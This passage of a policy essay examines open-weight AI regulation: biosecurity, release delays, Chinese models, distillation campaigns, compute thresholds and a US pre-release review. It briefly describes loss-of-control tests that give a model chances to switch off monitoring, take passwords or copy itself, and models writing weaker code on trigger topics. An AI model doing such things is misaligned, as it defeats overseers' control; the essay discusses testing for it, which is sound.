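Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and knowledge. This is the one advantage a capable open model could reduce, by giving attackers some of the same expertise. But the report is about biology in general and does not measure how much AI adds.

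Kapoor and Narayanan reply that knowledge is only one part of a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts try to get past the controls. These measures would work whether the attacker used a textbook, a closed model or an open one. Their view fits the trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with a core set of laboratory tasks, though that trial was small and used models from 2025.

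Their recommendations are good whatever happens to open models, but governments have to carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has neglected such work and that its policymaking is slow. A country that decides to rely on DNA screening instead of restricting models is safe only if the screening is in place.

The evidence supports different defaults for software and biology. Software defenders can win if they install fixes fast enough, and the obstacles are mostly money and staff. Vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software updates, however much money is spent. Filtering training data would let a developer act on this difference, if it works on frontier models.

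### Whom does a delay hold back?

Keeping a model closed to gain time delays some groups more than others. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through a front company, which a small hospital's security team can't do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this argument as a mathematical model.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute for the withheld model. If a group gets one at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the attackers have a 39% chance of still having no substitute after a year, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have added more to the defenders'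 expected capability, if it was equally useful to both groups.

This calculation leaves out the people who benefit most from publication, those with no other way to get such a model. They include petty criminals, and withholding the model does hinder them.

Giving selected defenders the model first can help only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute. Commey calculates that if defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one barely improves the odds. An article in Lawfare makes the same point using China's experience of covid. The country kept the virus out for two years but vaccinated too few people, and its vaccines were less potent than Western ones.

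Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent control's share rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it. The results show that "attackers will get it anyway" is not enough to justify publication. The decision also depends on how many other people would misuse the model and how much defenders would do with it.

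### Single points of failure

The signatories warn that restricting advanced AI to a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one provider has an outage, goes bankrupt or changes its rules, everyone who depends on it is affected at once.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 showed that users can lose access to a frontier model. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security. Aspen Digital says organisations now have to plan for losing frontier models, whether a government or the provider cuts them off. A downloaded model keeps working in either case. Brookings adds that a search-and-rescue drone or a self-driving car can't wait for a distant data centre to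 respond, and must keep working when the connection fails.

The signatories also point out that thieves can breach closed models. This is true, but it is an odd argument for publication, because the worst result of a breach is that people the developer didn't choose get the weights, and publishing the weights has the same result. After publication, though, defenders also have the model, and everyone knows the weights are public.

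Popular open models can be single points of failure too, because many products share their flaws. A business can reduce its dependence on any one provider by keeping an older open model as a backup. This works even if open models trail the frontier, as long as someone keeps publishing reasonably good ones.

### Prices, data and tools

Open models make it easier for new companies to compete. Any hosting company can offer the same downloaded model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. Aspen Digital reports that GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models on security tests at half the cost. Estimates of Kimi K3's discount range from modest to roughly 40% (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Customers can also use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one, as the signatories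 recommend.

Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses. But Kahn reports his argument that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computing too. If model prices fall, some of the profit moves to the companies that own chips and data centres, several of which signed the letter. Customers still gain, but the market may stay almost as concentrated as before.

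The supply of free frontier models is also not guaranteed. AI Frontiers acknowledges that only a few rich companies may be able to afford training them, and that those companies may share them only temporarily. Meta had long championed open models, but by August 2025 it was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable ones private.

The argument about data is harder to answer. A company that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise about what happens to its documents. AI Frontiers describes closed providers' privacy promises as "parchment guarantees" and the privacy of local models as a technical guarantee. The company can also adapt the model to its work and keep the improved version, even if the original developer disappears.

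These benefits are smaller for the many customers who use an open model through someone else's service, because the service can see their data just as the developer of a closed model could. Running a model locally also doesn't remove behaviour that its developer trained into it. Aspen Digital mentions concerns about censorship in Chinese models, which made up six of the seven best open models in early July 2026.

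### A check on companies

A worry about power underlies the practical arguments. AI Frontiers warns that if most work comes to depend on AI, people will have to "rent their digital plows" from a few companies, which it calls digital feudalism. Brookings also worries that a few closed providers could hold too much power. Such a company could raise prices, refuse customers it disliked, or decide which research went ahead. Some advocates fear governments at least as much, because an official can pressure five companies more easily than everyone with a copy of the weights.

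Sacks said in August 2026 that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Both could be right, because a model might be dangerous if anyone can use it and also give its owner more power than a private company should have. In that case, neither free publication nor unsupervised private control is a good answer.

Publishing a model lets more people use it, but it doesn't make those users equal. A company with a million chips can run a million copies of an open model, while a citizen with a laptop may be unable to run one. Publication does give customers an alternative when a company abuses its position, and the company knows they can leave. This is a real check, although for now it depends largely on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work.

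Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about where restrictions would lead. They argue that nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore need to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually research. They note that the US government once treated encryption software as a threat, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some of it. The government later withdrew those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

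Encryption is a helpful precedent, but it mainly protects people, while a frontier model can also be used to attack them. Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to every intervention. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and think it could give defenders time. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience works best against harms that society can recover from, which include most cyberattacks but perhaps not an engineered pandemic.

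### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said it had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he said a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and would hold models in long queues. Brookings and AI Frontiers express milder versions of the same concern.

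Rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it, because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose tests, lawyers and reports cost every developer $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of it on compliance and might close. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year, and $5 million is less than 0.01% of that.

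Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors. Many of these rules exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. This solves the problem for exempt start-ups, since they pay nothing to comply.

AI Frontiers objects that exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" for developers that grow past the limit. The fixed costs alone would be a fairly small burden. If the limit were $500 million in revenue, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just crossed it. Uncertain obligations are a bigger problem, particularly for an open developer that might be held responsible for what strangers do with its model. AI Frontiers also notes that the emerging standards of reasonable care are based mostly on what closed companies do. If reasonable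 care means monitoring users and closing accounts, an open developer can't comply, however much it spends.

Exemptions for small developers don't help small users either. A start-up that builds a medical assistant on a large open model may be exempt from every rule and still lose its product if the large developer can no longer publish its models. Most of the signatories are probably in this position or sell to companies that are. Whether large open models can pass the tests matters more to them than where the exemption begins.

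Kahn answers Sacks by comparing AI with restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, because losing even one or two open competitors would noticeably reduce competition.

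The charge of capture is therefore plausible against some rules but weak against others. A licence that only a closed service could obtain would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from their cheapest competitors. A test of dangerous abilities would protect them much less if its standards were published and the leading companies didn't control the evaluator. Sacks's objection about queues applies to both, and a government can answer it only by testing quickly.

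### What advocates would accept

Some advocates of openness already accept rules of this second kind. The AI Frontiers proposal would make open models legal by default but, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and explain their decision to publish. Özcan and colleagues would go further and let the assessed risk of each model determine how open it may be.

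In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a widely used open-source publishing system, proposes a test for blocking a model's release. A government would need clear evidence that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

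The first condition is reasonable, though a government could satisfy it only by testing models before publication. The second is harder to apply, because blocking an American model achieves little if a Chinese company is about to publish an equally dangerous one. Chinese officials could say the same about an American release. If both governments reason this way, neither will block any model, however dangerous.

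## Why ownership by American companies is said to matter

Many people who want frontier models tested also care who owns the developers, partly because a Chinese company might publish what the US government has blocked. But "American-owned" combines four claims, and ownership matters much more to some of them than to others.

| Claim | Does ownership matter? | Does it matter where the model runs? | Does testing help? |
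|---|---|---|---|
| American courts and agencies can reach the developer | Partly, but staff, assets and customers in the United States matter more | Yes, because American law reaches whoever runs the model there | No |
| The model is less likely to serve a hostile state | Yes, because a government can put pressure on its own companies | Yes, for users' data | Only a little |
| The United States keeps a strategic lead | Yes | Mainly through who controls the chips | It can measure the lead but not preserve it |
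| Users avoid hidden faults and censorship | Only as a clue | No | Yes, if the tests find them |

Legal reach depends on where a company has people and property, not on who owns it. If an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on American servers, a court can hold that company responsible for what happens to its customers, even if the court can't reach the developer.

Ownership matters most when the worry is about a hostile state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report of 20 November that the developers behind many American companies' AI increasingly "answer to Beijing". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two of the military procurement records the committees examined. One was a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that had to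 include DeepSeek, and the other called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

However, any army can download an open-weight model, and American ownership did not prevent the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's Llama. Ownership matters more for what a government can demand later, such as a secret version of a model or a user's records. A developer has no records to hand over if its users run the model themselves. According to IANS, the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China if a company keeps the model on American servers.

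The strategic lead depends on who can build the most capable models. An American shop that sorts complaints with a downloaded Chinese model may pay its developer nothing and send it no data, so it is hard to see how the shop helps China get ahead. USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues more indirectly that cheap open models help China put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce real-world data for improving the next models. But an American ban wouldn't interrupt that process.

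Testing is the main way to deal with hidden faults. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running such a model on an American server doesn't remove the fault. Testers can find it if they think to try those topics, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only after one rare phrase. While tests can miss such faults, a power grid operator can reasonably care who trained a model.

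However, a product's brand may not show who developed the underlying model. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

### Catching up with chips

A developer can catch up with its rivals by getting more computing power or by learning from their models. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them. He argues in his July post for Anthropic that more powerful models need more chips and that China can't make enough of its own, so it can't overtake the United States without American chips. Chip controls would also make it harder to train a model in secret for the Chinese army, which rules about open weights would not do.

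Companies can get around the export controls by smuggling chips into China or by using computers that stay in another country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

Stout doubts that the controls achieve much. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. He also expects that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has abundant electricity.

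Stout thinks that export controls can at best delay China. But if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, even a year or two could be valuable. The 2007 study covers other technologies and doesn't show how long China would need to replace the best AI chips. Stout also quotes Dean Ball's view that the controls are partly responsible for Chinese companies' decision to publish their weights. If Ball is right, the controls helped to create the free competitors that now worry Washington.

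### Catching up through distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, for example about programming, and trains its own model on the good answers. If the answers include the rival's step-by-step reasoning, the new model can also learn how to approach a problem. This takes much less computing power than training without those answers, so it makes up for some of the chips the developer lacks.

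Ordinary distillation is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is about developers that get another company's outputs by deception and against its terms of use.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes ways around American services' restrictions on access from China. Chinese companies allegedly go through proxies known as "transfer stations", or through resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a service blocks one way in, their software automatically switches to another.

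The accusations grew over the year. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a service has to look for links between accounts to detect such activity.

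In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The September advisory repeated this accusation and also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It said the distillation had totaled billions of tokens since late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three of those weeks. This timing doesn't rule out some late copying from Fable 5, or earlier copying from other Claude models.

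The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. But the scale doesn't show how good their models would have been without distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. This is plausible for a company that mostly copies, but less certain for one that also does good research.

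The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to share what they find, and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

Stout adds that the company selling access can see accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can. He worries that restricting open models would protect these companies from the consequences of their own weak security. Just Security suggests that companies take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. A company would at least have to prove its case there. None of these remedies depends on whether the copied model is open or closed.

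### How far American companies use Chinese models

The House committees began their investigation in April 2026 and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

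Use across the whole economy is hard to measure because free downloads leave no billing records. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings. But download counts don't measure use, since one person may download a model out of curiosity and another may build a business on it.

American companies use Chinese open-weight models for ordinary commercial reasons. Smalley (2026) reports in The Record article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees found the models cheap, easy to customise and good. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) says that many companies find it easier to adapt a downloaded model than to pay "top dollar" for a closed one they don't need. The best American open model in the committees' most recent ranking came tenth, behind six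 Chinese ones.

The committees' two Republican chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

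They are right about tracing, as Composer 2 shows. The comparison is weaker on how hard models are to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

The chairmen also expect Chinese developers to start charging once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Companies could keep using the versions they had downloaded but would lose access to later ones. That would be a real problem in a field that moves this fast, though it would affect them more slowly than losing a closed service overnight.

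The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies' systems and the work of federal contractors, allowing only limited exceptions, and would also ban them from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

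These measures are much narrower than a general ban, and would still let Airbnb use Qwen to answer its guests. The bill of materials is particularly sensible because it is useful regardless of one's view of China. A hospital could use it to check whether a newly discovered fault in an open model affects any of its software. American open models would address the reason companies choose Chinese ones, but the best of them still trail their Chinese rivals.

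### The proposed ban

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to go further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans.

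Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, says senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

Industry objected strongly. Besides the open letter that Nvidia led, 179 start-ups signed a separate one on 22 July. *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports their claim that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

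In August, the Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, and that the question of Chinese models remained unresolved. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

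A ban would have faced legal problems too. Stout points out that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may export to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its free model. The president's emergency economic powers don't cover informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Rules about contracts and cloud services would be more likely to hold up in court than a ban on a model file.

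The main practical objection, which Amodei shares, is that a domestic ban binds lawful businesses but not attackers. A bank would delete Kimi K3 to comply, but a ransomware gang would keep its copy. In the House chairmen's own example, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models banks may use would not have kept that tool from the attacker. It might have made defence harder, since defenders can also use Chinese models, as Hugging Face did to investigate its own break-in.

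This objection defeats the case for a ban only if the ban is meant to protect against attackers. If the worry is hidden faults or dependence, lawful users are the people at risk, so it makes sense to regulate them. The government can reasonably refuse to run a power station on a model it can't check, but it has a much weaker case for stopping a delivery company from using the same model to sort photographs of menus.

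Just Security prefers safety tests for all capable models entering the American market, whatever their origin. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, since it already requires both foreign and domestic developers to submit models for review before offering them to the public, though mainly to control their content. But an American test would have little effect on a developer that publishes its model's weights for free.

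### Allies who depend on American models

For Britain or France, an American company is also a foreign one. It answers to American courts, and the American government can order it to stop serving customers there, as happened to users of Fable 5 in allied countries in June 2026. According to Just Security, Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, responded that a country relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

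The US government has the same fear about its own suppliers. A week before the suspension, it stated in a memorandum on AI and national security that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. US allies could reasonably ask for the same assurance, but American providers of closed AI services can't give it while Washington can cut off access.

Allies can reduce this dependence by supporting their own developers or keeping copies of open models. Because the best open models are Chinese, keeping copies may replace reliance on American companies with reliance on Chinese ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that widespread use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage and can spread its ideology and security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". An ally has to weigh these risks against the risk that an American supplier will cut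 it off immediately. Keeping American models closed and their supply unpredictable makes the Chinese alternative more attractive, which is the opposite of what supporters of American leadership want.

### The Paris Call and the limits of national rules

National rules can't solve the problem of published weights, because a model released in one country is available in every other country. An international testing scheme would help. The most recent attempt at one is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

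The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They agree to create a public repository and publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. This would let a government without a large testing body compare results from several countries. The signatories also want faster warnings about serious incidents.

The commitments are weaker where they would burden developers most. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes it easy for a reluctant company to avoid. They promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any copy that someone else has downloaded. They acknowledge that people can strip safeguards from open models and the importance of addressing this without losing the benefits of openness, but they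 don't agree on how to do so.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no deadline for the common framework. American participation is partial, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed but Google, Meta and the US government did not. Neither China nor any Chinese developer signed, so the companies that publish the strongest open models have made none of the declaration's commitments.

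## Which models are covered, how they are tested, and who can block them

Officials have to decide which models to test before they know how dangerous the models are. Most laws therefore select models based on the amount of computing used to train them, the size of the company that developed them, or both.

### Counting the training compute

A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is:

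training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over a limit of 10²⁵ but only 12% of a limit of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would reach the higher limit if it were trained on about 167 trillion tokens.

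| Rule | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

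The model in the example would fall into the EU's strictest tier regardless of who built it, but neither American state's law would cover it. Anthropic would cover it only if the developer also passed one of the two company tests. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so their thresholds mostly determine who has to publish and report.

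The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations belongs in its strictest tier. The developer has to notify the European Commission, but it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities that would justify that tier. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the tier. This makes the rule more accurate than a fixed cut-off, but someone has to examine the borderline cases.

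The EU exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence from some of the technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends in the strictest tier, where open developers have to evaluate their models and reduce severe risks just as closed ones do. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

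### Why compute is a weakening proxy

No research has found that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, was a rough way of catching the generation of models after GPT-4. They accept the use of a proxy, since laws routinely rely on them, but argue that this one is getting worse.

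In September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1. Many people had expected a much larger model, but OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, but a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computing because it happens after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was far smaller and could still beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

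Distillation weakens the proxy further, because it lets a developer gain abilities with much less training compute.

Deciding which computing counts as training is also becoming harder. The initial stage, where a model learns to predict text, used to take about 99% of its training compute. By 2025, observers quoted by Ball and Ramakrishnan thought later stages took 10 to 20%. If later stages took 20% for the model in the example, counting them would raise its total from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

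How a law treats synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can matter more. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this adds 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as the training itself. The law has to specify whether that compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar unclear cases, such as runs that fail and restart, experiments that bring no improvement, and models that keep learning while people use them. They warn that states could treat these cases differently and that companies could adjust how they count compute to stay just below a threshold.

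A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier, and a small agency has to divide its attention among them. Raising the threshold fixes that problem but exempts more small, capable models.

### Covering the company, or testing for capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. The rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for a separate rule on each one. A company's spending is easier to check than the compute behind one model, and a regulator could look at dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a thief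 stealing a new training method.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI, tied coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development so that smaller companies could avoid unnecessary federal requirements, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

Company-size thresholds can miss dangerous models built by small companies. Anthropic's proposal makes this worse by covering only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earned $200 million from AI and spent $700 million a year on research would be exempt from all the rules, even if it planned to publish the weights of a model close to the frontier. Open-weight developers are particularly likely to be in this position, because they give away the product that closed developers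 sell. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic does want an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, which would give the agency a chance to close the gap.

A capability test would measure what lawmakers care about, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models get cheaper to train. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it passes that threshold, so the threshold can't be the only way to decide which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that people still disagree about which properties are dangerous, and that one purpose of early regulation is to find out.

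A sensible arrangement would require developers who exceed a low threshold for either compute or spending to run a short set of screening tests. The results would determine who faces a full review. A small developer would pay for a few days of testing instead of a full compliance programme, and a surprisingly capable small model would be harder to miss.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

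The federal scheme is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by the sponsors of a House bill, called the order an important step but noted doubts about whether the law could keep up.

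In August the White House showed some companies the framework for carrying out the order, but it has not published the document. Axios' *Scoop*, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models. As far as is publicly known, that was still the case in early December, though outsiders could easily miss a change to an unpublished document.

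The order classifies the process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities, and there is a good argument for some secrecy. If the government published the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and the results would mean little. Attackers might also learn which systems worry the government most.

Secrecy about the tests doesn't justify hiding the rules on coverage and procedure. Axios reports that companies the White House didn't invite to its meetings remained uninformed about the framework. A company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know whether its model qualifies, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. The tax authorities publish the tax code but not the formula they use to choose which returns to audit. The White House could similarly publish its definitions and deadlines while keeping the tests secret.

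Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a government can stop them only before they are released.

It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme still is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A company may be officially free to refuse but unwilling to risk the consequences.

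### From submission to appeal

A developer with a closed model almost ready for release would first have to choose which version to submit. Axios says officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Later training can change what a model does, so submitting late lets testers examine something very similar to what the public will get. But by then the company has announced dates and promised the model to customers, so a serious problem found on day 25 is expensive to fix.

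While the government reviews the model, the framework would keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and record who uses it. These precautions matter because testers often need a version without its safeguards, which would be especially valuable to a thief. Anthropic wants anyone with this access to have security that matches the harm a leak could do. Various administration officials would take part in the review, rather than a single office. This brings in more expertise but makes it less clear who is responsible for the result.

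The tests differ for each of the four severe risks:

- For biological weapons, specialists ask the model about the difficult steps in making a pathogen and check whether its advice would work. They may also compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.
- For cyberattacks, testers give the model simulated networks to break into and real software flaws to exploit, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.
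- For loss of control, they put the model in a realistic job and give it chances to switch off monitoring, take passwords or copy itself somewhere else.
- For automated research, they give it tasks from AI engineers' own work and compare its results with theirs.

Testers can run many of these tests twice, with the safeguards off to measure what the model can do and with them on to measure what an ordinary user could get from it. The results with safeguards on may justify releasing a closed model even if the results with them off are alarming, but for an open-weight model the results with safeguards off matter most.

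Officials then have to turn the results into a legal finding, which is difficult because tests measure abilities and most laws are about harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A test might show that a model completes a simulated network attack in six attempts out of ten. To judge whether that ability could lead to $1 billion in damage, someone has to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how well real networks would resist and how quickly victims would recover, and honest experts could easily disagree about those estimates.

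If the finding is bad, a government with the power to block can fine the developer, delay the release or restrict a model already in use. A bipartisan House bill from July would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, such an order wouldn't reach downloaded copies.

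Developers also need a way to appeal. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that three senators were negotiating in September would let companies challenge a block in federal court. An appeal protects the developer only if it is quick, because after six months nobody would want to buy the model any more.

### Three bills in Congress

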